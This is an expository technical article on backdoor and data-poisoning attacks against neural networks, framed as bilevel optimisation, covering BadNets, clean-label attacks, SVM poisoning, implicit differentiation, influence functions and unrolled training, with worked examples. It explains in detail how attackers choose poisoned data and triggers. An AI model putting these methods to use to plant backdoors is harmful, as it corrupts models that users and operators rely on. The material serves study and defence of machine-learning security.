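# Backdoor attacks on neural networks as bilevel optimisation problems

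## Backdoors, poisoned training data and problems with two levels

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might recognise ordinary stop signs as well as any other classifier, but label a stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means altering some of the examples a model learns from. A model produced by manipulated training is called a poisoned model.

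An attacker who wants to choose the altered examples well has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The quality of the choice depends on the model that results from it, and training that model is itself an optimisation problem. Mathematicians call such a nested pair a bilevel problem. Battista Biggio and colleagues used this approach to attack simple classifiers in 2012, five years before anyone demonstrated a backdoor in a deep network. Much of the later work on optimised triggers takes the same form.

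### Training, and a backdoor with nothing to optimise

In supervised learning a network $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ receives inputs $x_i$ paired with correct labels $y_i$. A loss function $L$ gives a number for each example, small when the network's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training looks for the parameters that make the total as small as possible:

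$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

"Arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes the sum smallest. Nobody can find that value exactly for a deep network, so practitioners take many small steps downhill, each computed from a random handful of examples. The formula doesn't depend on where the examples came from, so anyone who adds examples adds terms to the sum and can move its minimum.

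*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the returned model if it is accurate enough on held-out examples. The user also fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger. The same weights must both classify ordinary inputs and detect the trigger. To achieve this, Gu and colleagues needed only to copy some training images, stamp a fixed patch on the copies, change their labels to the target label and train on the enlarged set. They chose the patch by hand, so *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes BadNets as a heuristic attack, separate from bilevel methods.

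The attack worked very well on both handwritten digits and traffic signs. For the digits, the patch was a single bright pixel, or a small group of them, in a corner that is dark in every clean image. Gu and colleagues tried the single pixel on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the false label. On American traffic signs, each of three sticker-like patches made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained network. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

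The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After the American network was adapted to Swedish signs using clean data, the trigger still reduced its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The drop was much smaller for a network without the backdoor, from 72.7% to 70.2%.

Gu and colleagues used ordinary training, except that in some of the digit runs they had to change the step size and batch size before the error would settle. Someone who only contributes data could not make these changes, because they require control of the training.

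### How researchers score an attack

The main figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as a probability over fresh examples, with $T$ for the function that applies the trigger:

$$\Pr\big[\, f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\big]$$

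The condition after the bar removes inputs that already belong to the target class. Not every paper seems to apply it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, list attack success rates for models with no backdoor of about 10% on a ten-class image collection and about 1% on collections with a hundred classes. Counting the target class's own images would give roughly these rates. Including them hardly matters for an attack that reaches 95%, but with ten classes a reported 13% is only about three percentage points above the rate for a model with no backdoor.

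Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker must keep it high, or the victim will discard the model. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples the attacker may alter, and it can be tiny. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 examples to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 and reached attack success rates above 90%.

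A clean-label attack leaves every altered example with its correct label. This matters because a BadNets-style example is visibly mislabelled, such as a picture of a frog with a patch in the corner and the label "bird". Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by loss, and found about 20 of the 100 poisoned images among the 300 with the highest loss. They then tried stamping the patch only on images that already belonged to the target class, but the attack became much less effective. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% attack success. They argue that a network can already recognise a correctly labelled bird from its feathers and beak, so it can classify the image without relying on the patch.

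### Backdoors among other kinds of poisoning

Surveys of poisoning usually distinguish three goals: indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to do badly on ordinary inputs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to work normally except on a few particular inputs, such as one person's photograph, which the attacker does not alter at test time. A backdoor attacker does alter the test input, by adding a trigger, which lets them control the model's output on almost any input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) makes this its main distinction, separating attacks that tamper with only the training data from attacks that tamper with both training and testing.

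Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a model trained without tampering. A backdoor attacker chooses the model's weakness in advance instead of searching for one that is already there.

### A leader and a follower

Bilevel problems go back to a kind of game that economists name after Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader moves first, a follower sees the move and makes the best reply, and the leader knows this in advance. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, set out the correspondence. If the leader chooses $x$ to lower a cost $f$, and the follower chooses $y$ to lower a different cost $g$, the leader's problem is

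$$\min_{x} \; f\big(x, y^*(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^*(x) \in \arg\min_{y} \; g(x,y)$$

The minimisation over $y$ is the inner problem, which the follower solves afresh for every $x$. The minimisation over $x$ is the outer problem.

A small example shows why the leader should anticipate the follower's response. Let the leader's cost be $x^2 + (y-2)^2$ and the follower's be $(y-x)^2$, so that the follower always copies the leader and plays $y = x$. The leader's cost would be zero at $x = 0$ and $y = 2$, but the follower will never answer 0 with 2. A leader who treats $y$ as fixed, whatever its current value, minimises only the $x^2$ term and plays $x = 0$. The follower then plays 0 as well, and the leader's cost is 4. A leader who anticipates the copying substitutes $y = x$, minimises $x^2 + (x-2)^2$, and plays $x = 1$ at a cost of 2. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode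 Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026) gives the general condition that, at the leader's optimum, the total derivative of the leader's cost, which includes the follower's response, is zero, while the partial derivative with the follower held fixed need not be. Researchers who work on poisoning call this total derivative the hypergradient, and much of the technical literature is about computing or avoiding it.

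Min-max problems are the special case in which the two players' interests are exactly opposed, so that $g = -f$ and the follower's best reply is the leader's worst outcome. Zhang and colleagues call this case much simpler. It is simpler because the slope of $g$ in the direction of $y$ is zero at the follower's optimum (assuming no constraint on $y$ prevents this), so the slope of $f = -g$ in that direction is zero too. A slight shift in the reply therefore doesn't change the leader's outcome to first order, and the leader can treat the reply as fixed when taking the next small step. In the copying example, the players' interests differ without being opposed, so this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

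### The general formulation

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write the backdoor attack as

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^*) + L(\mathcal{V}_t^{\,t}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^*)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta)$$

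The second line is the victim's training and the first is the attacker's goal. The symbols are:

- $\delta$, the perturbation that the attacker applies to the training examples under their control, and $\Delta$, the set of perturbations they allow themselves. A limit on how far any pixel may move, for example, belongs in $\Delta$.
- $\mathcal{D}$, the clean training data, and $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$, the attacker's examples after perturbation. The victim trains on the union of the two. The poison budget fixes the size of $\mathcal{D}_p$.
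- $\mathcal{M}$, the machine learning model, and $\theta$, its parameters. $\theta^*$ is what training returns, so it changes whenever $\delta$ changes.
- $\mathcal{L}$, the training loss, including any regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme parameters), and $L$, the plain loss that the attacker uses to judge the result.
- $\mathcal{V}$, a set of clean validation examples that play no part in training, and $\mathcal{V}_t^{\,t}$, validation examples to which the attacker has added the trigger $t$. The subscript marks them as the attacker's targets and the superscript marks the trigger.

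In the second term of the outer problem, the triggered examples must have the attacker's label, so that a low loss means a successful attack. The first term keeps clean accuracy high. Without it, a model that gave every input the attacker's label would be a perfect solution. Both terms use validation data because the backdoor has to work on images the model is given later, which the attacker cannot know exactly in advance.

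Separate symbols for the perturbation $\delta$ and the trigger $t$ are useful because the two are related differently in different attacks. In BadNets, the same patch serves as both. In Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack by Hossein Souri and colleagues, the attacker optimises $\delta$, and the trigger never appears in the training images. Other methods learn the trigger and stamp it on the training data. BadNets is the degenerate case of the formula, in which $\Delta$ contains only one perturbation, so the outer problem disappears and only training remains. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) make the equivalent observation in *Backdoor Learning*, using their own notation, where a non-optimised attack is one whose set of possible triggers has a single member.

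Cinà and colleagues derive the other kinds of poisoning from the same template. Removing the trigger from the second term gives targeted poisoning. Dropping the second term and maximising the first gives indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker tries to raise the loss on clean data while the victim tries to lower it. This is close to a min-max problem, but the two losses are computed on different datasets, so they are not exact opposites. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker and the victim both want good performance on clean data. Their interests conflict only on triggered inputs, which the victim doesn't think to check.

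### Who solves which problem

The formula above describes a data poisoner, an attacker who can alter some training data but does not run the training. Chen and colleagues studied a strict case in which the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set and could add only a few examples. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker is the leader and the victim is the follower. Training belongs in the inner problem because the victim will carry it out later, beyond the attacker's control. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model trains a surrogate model to stand in for it. *HeteroHBA* (2025), an attack on networks that process graphs, puts the surrogate's training in the inner problem and a trigger generator in the outer one.

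In Gu and colleagues' attack, the attacker supplies the trained model, which gives them more power than supplying only the training data. Li and colleagues distinguish third-party datasets, training platforms and models, and note that the attacker's powers grow in that order while the defender's shrink. For example, a victim who receives only a finished model can't clean the training data. The supplier has to get the model past the victim's accuracy check, but can otherwise set the weights freely.

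An attacker who supplies the model controls both the model and the trigger, so there is no separate follower, and some papers reverse the nesting, putting the model's parameters in the outer problem and the trigger in the inner one. Li and colleagues' own bilevel form does this, as do *PASTA* (2026), an attack on vision transformers (a common type of image network), and a 2021 formulation by Doan and colleagues that *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) reproduces. LIRA, the best-known method for training a trigger generator and a classifier together, also assumes that the attacker supplies the model.

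Such problems would not need two levels if the inner problem picked the trigger that minimises the backdoor loss and the outer problem minimised the clean loss plus that same backdoor loss. The clean loss does not involve the trigger, so nesting the two minimisations would give the same answer as minimising over model and trigger jointly. This equivalence fails in all three formulations because each penalises conspicuousness at only one level. Li and colleagues put the penalty in the outer problem. *PASTA* has a visibility term in the inner problem, where Doan and colleagues have a term that keeps the network's internal features for triggered inputs close to those for clean ones. The second level therefore matters here, but much less than it does in data poisoning, where the inner problem is somebody else's entire training run.

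The attacker's position does not determine which variable is optimised in the inner problem either, so readers have to check each paper. In *BadBone* (2026), the attacker supplies a large pretrained image model, which the victim adapts by learning a visual prompt, an addition to the input that steers the model while its weights stay frozen. The attacker poisons the model in the inner problem and uses the outer problem to imitate the prompt that the victim will learn.

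### Why search for a trigger at all

A hand-picked patch can exceed 90% attack success with 50 poisoned examples, so bilevel optimisation is worth the added complexity only when this simpler attack is too conspicuous or fails.

A simple patch largely fails as a backdoor when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Turner and colleagues made those images harder to recognise, so that the network had to rely on the patch. This took some optimisation, but they optimised the images against a fixed, previously trained model, not through the victim's training. A solid patch in the same corner of many images is also easy to spot, and an attacker who wants a fainter pattern has to find one that the network will still learn.

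An attacker may also aim to poison less data or shorten the training run. *TooBad* (2026) concerns diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. A backdoor in such a model has to expand its range of outputs to include an image the attacker has chosen. The attack first optimises the trigger so that the unpoisoned model's output is already close to that image. Poisoning then has to expand the range less. *TooBad* reports a lower poison rate and an order of magnitude less time spent planting the backdoor.

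The clearest reason to optimise a trigger is that fixed triggers do badly against some training methods. In contrastive learning, the network trains on unlabelled images, learning to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of one image and to spread different images apart. Because there are no labels to change, earlier attacks put a fixed trigger on images of the target class and relied on the network to associate the two. Sun and colleagues argue that contrastive learning hinders this association, because cropping and recolouring the images damages the trigger, and spreading different images apart separates the poisoned images from one another. On a hundred-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, two earlier attacks with non-optimised triggers reached attack success rates of 6% to 14% and 36% to 47%, depending on the variant of contrastive learning. A trigger optimised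 against a simulated victim reached 96% or more. Non-optimised triggers do not always fail, however, since one of the two earlier attacks reached 86% in one setting on a different dataset.

Cinà and colleagues describe optimised triggers as more effective and stealthier but requiring more computation, and for large networks the computation can be prohibitive. Li and colleagues point to a second problem, which is harder to solve with more hardware. An optimised trigger tends to overfit to the model, or even the stage of training, on which the attacker computed it, and then works less well on the victim's model. A hand-drawn patch does not have this problem because it is not computed from any particular model.

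## 2012 to 2017: poisoning models whose training can be solved exactly

To improve a poisoned example in small steps, an attacker has to know how the trained model will change when the example changes. For some simple models, calculus gives this change as a derivative, and three papers between 2012 and 2017 used it to attack such models. Their attackers wanted a classifier that made more mistakes overall, a model with particular weights, or wrong answers on a few chosen test images. None of the three papers planted a backdoor, but later backdoor research adopted the bilevel formulation and the derivative from this work.

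### One bad digit among a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose training is well understood. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that has as wide a margin as possible, and its training loss penalises each example that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. This training problem is convex, so any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, and standard software can find one to high accuracy.

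The attacker adds one example to the training set, gives it a fixed label, and searches for the feature values that do the most damage. Biggio and colleagues measured damage by the hinge loss on a separate set of clean examples. The hinge loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the example falls short of that margin.

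Biggio and colleagues computed the slope of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoning example, because blind search would require retraining the SVM for every candidate, and a digit image has 784 pixels to vary. At the optimum, each training example exactly on the edge of the margin satisfies an equation. When the attacker's example moves slightly, the SVM's parameters must shift so that these equations still hold. Solving a small system of linear equations gives this shift, which Biggio and colleagues call the response of the solution. They took the technique from earlier work by Cauwenberghs and Poggio on updating an SVM when new data arrive.

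They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images per run. The attack began with an ordinary digit carrying the wrong label and altered it gradually. In the runs they show, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The wrong label alone raised it much less. The alterations were easy to see and made some visual sense, since the lower part of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1 and the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8. Adding more poisoned images raised the error steadily, although results varied a lot from run to run.

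With only a hundred training images, a single image had far more influence than it would in practice. The attacker also had to know the learning algorithm and the exact training data. Biggio and colleagues call the assumption about the data generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could use a substitute sample from the same source. They describe the need to control the label as an important practical limitation, since the users of a spam filter, for example, decide what counts as spam. The derivative is valid only while no training example moves onto or off the edge of the margin, so they took many tiny steps.

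Cinà and colleagues treat this as the pioneering bilevel attack. They classify it as indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, so a victim who checked the accuracy would probably notice the drop.

### Replacing training with an equation

The SVM calculation depended on the details of SVMs. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) gave a version that covers many learners, writing the attack explicitly as a bilevel problem. Because such problems are NP-hard in general, they considered only victims whose training is convex and attackers who change the data continuously, for example by adjusting a measurement. They left discrete changes, such as flipping a label, for later work.

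When the training loss is smooth and convex and the parameters are unconstrained, the parameters minimise the loss exactly when its gradient is zero. The attacker can therefore replace the inner problem with an equation that sets the gradient at $\theta^*$ to zero. If the parameters are constrained, the attacker instead uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities. Either replacement turns the bilevel problem into a constrained problem with one level.

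The equation rarely gives a formula for $\theta^*$, but the attacker can still differentiate it, using a technique called implicit differentiation. *Self-Tuning Networks* (MacKay, Vicol and colleagues, 2019) traces the technique's use on neural networks to a 1996 paper by Larsen and colleagues on tuning training settings.

Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta)$ be the training loss when the attacker has applied the perturbation $\delta$, and let $F(\theta,\delta)$ be the attacker's outer loss. By the chain rule, the hypergradient has two parts:

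$$\frac{dF}{d\delta} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial F}{\partial \delta}}_{\text{direct term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta}}_{\text{response term}}$$

The direct term is the change in the outer loss when $\delta$ changes and the model stays fixed. The response term is the change in the outer loss that comes through the retrained model. Everything in the response term is easy to compute except $d\theta^*/d\delta$, the rate at which the trained parameters change as the data change.

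Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*, derive that factor in a few lines. Training reaches an optimum for every $\delta$, so the gradient of the training loss is zero for every $\delta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(\theta^*(\delta),\, \delta\big) = 0$$

A quantity that is always zero has a derivative of zero. The left side depends on $\delta$ twice, once directly and once through $\theta^*$, so differentiating gives two terms:

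$$\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\mathcal{L} \;+\; \nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\mathcal{L}\;\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta} \;=\; 0$$

Solving for the unknown gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta} \;=\; -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\mathcal{L}$$

The last factor, the mixed second derivative, measures how much the gradient of the training loss at the old optimum changes when the attacker slightly alters the data. The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\mathcal{L}$ is the Hessian of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the change in gradient into the distance the parameters must move to bring the gradient back to zero. For the same change in gradient, the parameters must move farther in directions where the loss curves less. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters against the new gradient.

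The Hessian must be invertible because, if the training loss is perfectly flat in some direction, a change in $\delta$ does not determine how far the optimum moves in that direction. Suppose the training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-\delta)^2$. Any pair of parameters that adds up to $\delta$ is optimal, so when $\delta$ rises by 0.1, the optimum could move by raising $\theta_1$, raising $\theta_2$, or raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 4.9. The Hessian's four entries are all 1, so it has no inverse. MacKay and colleagues quote a condition that rules this out. If the training loss has continuous second derivatives and its Hessian is positive definite at the solution (the loss curves upwards in every direction), then for all nearby $\delta$ there is a single solution, and it moves smoothly. Mei and Zhu point out that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the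 condition.

### A worked example

Take a model with one parameter and the training loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\delta) = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta-\delta)^2$$

The first term can stand for a clean example that pulls $\theta$ towards 1, and the second for a poisoned example that pulls it towards $\delta$. Setting the derivative $(\theta-1)+(\theta-\delta)$ to zero gives $\theta^* = (1+\delta)/2$, halfway between the two. The attacker would like $\theta$ to be 3 and pays a small price for a large $\delta$:

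$$F(\theta,\delta) = \tfrac12(\theta-3)^2 + 0.05\,\delta^2$$

Start at $\delta = 1$, where $\theta^* = 1$.

- The direct term is $0.1\,\delta = +0.1$.
- The Hessian is 2 and the mixed second derivative is $-1$, so $d\theta^*/d\delta = -\tfrac12\times(-1) = \tfrac12$. This agrees with the formula for $\theta^*$.
- The slope of the outer loss in $\theta$ is $1-3 = -2$, so the response term is $-2\times\tfrac12 = -1$.
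- The hypergradient is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$.

A negative hypergradient means that raising $\delta$ lowers the attacker's loss. An attacker who drops the response term is left with $+0.1$ and lowers $\delta$ instead. Continuing this way leads to $\delta = 0$ and an outer loss of 3.125, up from 2.05 at the start. Following the full hypergradient leads to $\delta \approx 3.57$ and a loss of about 0.89.

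In data poisoning, the direct term is usually exactly zero. In the backdoor objective from the survey by Cinà and colleagues, for example, $\delta$ affects the objective only through the trained model, because the attacker measures success on validation examples that do not include the poisoned ones. MacKay and colleagues describe this case for bilevel problems in general, and note that a method without the response term never updates the outer variable.

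### Wine, spam and a frozen lake

Mei and Zhu modelled an attacker who trades off two goals, bringing the trained model close to a target model and changing the data as little as possible. They tried this on three learners.

One experiment attacked an SVM that uses 11 measurements to predict whether a wine is good. The hypothetical goal was to make alcohol appear to be the only measurement that matters. With 1,600 wines, the optimised attack reached the target model with a data change of 370 on the paper's scale. A simpler attack, which moved each wine just far enough to fit the target model, required a change of 515. Another experiment attacked a logistic regression spam filter trained on 4,601 emails, with the goal of making it ignore the word "credit". The optimised attack required a change of 232, compared with 390 for setting the word's frequency to zero in every email.

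The third experiment used a century of records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. A straight line fitted to the records slopes downwards by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted it flat. Linear regression is simple enough that Mei and Zhu could write down the best attack without any descent. The best attack altered every year's figure when they measured the attacker's effort by the sum of squared changes, but only the last year's, by a large amount, when they used the sum of absolute changes. The choice of which records to alter therefore depended heavily on the measure of effort, which an analyst looking for tampering would not know. Mei and Zhu still thought such calculations could help defenders choose which records a person should check.

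These attackers had more freedom than a typical data poisoner. They knew the learning algorithm completely and, in the wine and spam experiments, could change the measurements of every training example, though not the labels. The attacks changed the model's weights in a way that affects all inputs, not only inputs containing a trigger.

Goldblum and colleagues list similar attacks from the same period on the linear models LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. Xiao and colleagues poisoned all three in a 2015 study of malware detection.

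### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, arrived at the same derivative through statistics. They wanted to explain a model's prediction by finding the training examples responsible for it. Removing each example and retraining would show its effect directly, but this is far too slow for thousands of examples. The influence function, which statisticians had studied since the 1970s, avoids this retraining by computing how the optimum moves when an example is given a tiny amount of extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss.

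$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $L$ its loss and $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss. This is the implicit formula with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$. The extra weight adds a term $\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ to the training loss, and the mixed second derivative of that term in $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$ is the gradient of $L$. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the training example's influence on that test loss. To find the effect of changing a training image's pixels, Koh and Liang replace the gradient of $L(z,\theta)$ with its mixed second derivative in pixels and parameters, and the product is then the response term of a poisoning attack. They say that their attack is mathematically equivalent to those of Biggio and colleagues and Mei and Zhu.

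Their main technical contribution was to reduce the computation the formula requires. With $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. But an attacker or analyst needs only the product of the inverse with one vector, the gradient of the test loss. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient, without constructing the Hessian, and repeating such multiplications approximates the product with the inverse. The result for each test example can be reused for all the training examples. On a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters, trained by logistic regression on 55,000 images, the predicted effects of removing influential examples closely matched the effects of removing them and retraining.

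Koh and Liang attacked a classifier that used Inception v3, a large image network, to tell dogs from fish. They froze everything except the top layer, so training amounted to logistic regression on fixed features, and the inner problem was convex again. The unpoisoned model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they searched separately for changes to a few of the 1,800 training images that would flip the prediction. Changing one training image was enough for 57% of these test images, changing two for 77%, and changing ten for all but one.

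Koh and Liang limited each change so that the image stayed the same after rounding to 8 bits, the precision of an ordinary image file. No human could see such a change, but saving the poisoned image as an 8-bit file would erase it, so the experiment shows the model's sensitivity more than a practical attack. The changes were much larger in the network's top feature layer, about as large as the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class, and they suggest that a defender might detect the changes there. They also expected the attack to get harder as the training set grows.

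One of their tests was a small step towards an attack that generalises. They took 30 photographs of one dog in different poses and places, and altered a single training image to raise the average loss on all of them. The alteration flipped 16 of the 30 predictions. But they used all 30 photographs to design it, whereas a backdoor trigger has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen.

### Why the method stops at neural networks

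The success on Inception depended on the frozen layers. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) write that implicit differentiation had restricted poisoning to a class of learners that excluded neural networks, and that all earlier attacks had been on two-class problems. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the underlying requirement is that the inner problem can be solved exactly. A network with all its layers trained fails to meet this requirement in several ways.

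A deep network's training loss is not convex, so a zero gradient no longer identifies the best parameters, and there may be many minima, each with its own response to a change in the poison. Gould and colleagues give the example of the inner loss $xy^4 + 2x^2y^3 - 12y^2$. At $x = 1$, its slope in $y$ is zero at two minima and one maximum. The implicit formula gives a response of about $-1.70$ at one minimum and $+0.20$ at the other. If $x$ were the poison and $y$ the model's parameter, an attacker who didn't know which minimum the victim would reach couldn't tell whether increasing $x$ would raise or lower $y$. Training a deep network can end in different places depending on its random starting weights and the order of the examples. Bilevel problems whose inner solution is not unique have their own theory.

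Deep networks are also not trained to an exact minimum in practice. The derivation sets the gradient to zero, so when the gradient isn't zero, the formula describes the movement of a point that training never reached. Koh and Liang had this problem with a convolutional network of only 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps and whose Hessian was not positive definite. They added constant curvature in every direction, a fix called damping, which in effect replaces the true loss surface near the stopping point with a bowl-shaped approximation. The predicted effects of removing examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones. This is encouraging for a network of this size but weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger, and influence scores later did badly on language models.

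The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. A network with a million parameters, small by 2017 standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which takes up about four terabytes at 32-bit precision. Inverting it directly would take about $10^{18}$ operations, and the attacker would have to repeat the inversion after each change to the poison, because the Hessian changes too. Koh and Liang avoid storing the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, but their method still relies on positive curvature and a model close to its minimum.

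In August 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed differentiating through the training steps instead of using the optimality condition. This approach, known as unrolling, requires only that each step be a smooth function of the one before.

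## 2017 to 2020: differentiating through the training of a neural network

Unrolling replaces the exact minimum of the training loss with the weights that training produces after some number of steps. Those weights are the output of a long but ordinary computation, so the chain rule applies to them even if training never reached a minimum. Before unrolling was used in poisoning, Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, derived such derivatives for optimisation that stops after a fixed number of iterations.

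### From the last step back to the first

Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps. It contains the weights and anything else the training algorithm carries from one step to the next, such as a running average of past gradients. Each step computes a new state from the old one and the attacker's perturbation $\delta$:

$$s_{t+1} = h(s_t, \delta), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

The attacker's outer loss $F$ depends on the final state $s_T$. The perturbation affects every step that uses poisoned data, and later steps pass each effect on. Let $A_t$ be the derivative of step $t$'s output with respect to the incoming state, and $B_t$ its derivative with respect to $\delta$. The hypergradient is then

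$$\frac{dF}{d\delta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \delta} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_T}\, A_{T-1} A_{T-2} \cdots A_{t+1}\, B_t$$

Each term in the sum is the effect of $\delta$ at one step, carried forward to the end of training. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, set out the usual way to compute it:

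1. Run training forwards and keep every state.
2. Start a vector $a$ at the slope of $F$ with respect to the final state.
3. Go through the steps from last to first. At each one, add $aB_t$ to a running total, then replace $a$ with $aA_t$.
4. Add the direct term $\partial F/\partial\delta$ to the total.

For gradient descent with step size $\eta$, $A_t$ is the identity matrix minus $\eta$ times the Hessian, and $B_t$ is $-\eta$ times the mixed second derivative. The implicit formula uses the same second derivatives, but unrolling only multiplies vectors by $A_t$ and $B_t$ and never inverts the Hessian.

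The difficulty is that memory grows in proportion to the number of training steps. $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the state at step $t$, and the backward pass uses the states in reverse order, so the first state has to remain available until the end. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a network whose parameters fill about a gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times in training, so that storing their history would take tens of terabytes.

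An attacker can save only some of the states and recompute the rest. With 10,000 steps, this cuts the number of states in memory to the order of a hundred and doubles the computation time. The attacker can also compute the derivatives forwards, alongside training. This needs no saved states, but it requires updating a matrix with one column for each outer variable. This is practical for tuning two training settings, but a single 28-by-28 image of a digit has 784 pixels, so the computation would take hundreds of times as long.

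### The cost of looking only a few steps ahead

The scalar example from the previous section shows what happens when the attacker unrolls too few steps. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with step size 0.25, and the attacker's current choice is $\delta = 1$. Each training step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \tfrac12\theta_t + \tfrac14(1+\delta)$$

so $A = \tfrac12$ and $B = \tfrac14$ throughout. After one step $\theta = 0.5$, and the slope of the outer loss is $0.5 - 3 = -2.5$. The response term is $-2.5 \times 0.25 = -0.625$, and adding the direct term of $0.1$ gives $-0.525$.

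After two steps, $\theta = 0.75$ and the slope is $-2.25$. We then work backwards from the second step, which contributes $-2.25 \times 0.25 = -0.5625$. Multiplying the slope by $A$ gives $-1.125$, so the first step contributes $-1.125 \times 0.25 = -0.28125$. Adding the direct term gives a total of about $-0.744$.

| Unrolled steps | $\theta$ | $d\theta/d\delta$ | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
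| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.525 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.744 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.4375 | −0.830 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.484 | −0.884 |
| Trained to the minimum | 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

The gradient has the right sign from the first unrolled step, which is already better than dropping the response term, but it is still biased. An attacker who always unrolls one step from $\theta = 0$ underestimates how strongly the model responds to the poison, and so settles at $\delta \approx 4.23$ instead of 3.57. Once the victim trains fully, the attacker's loss is about 0.97, when it could have been 0.89.

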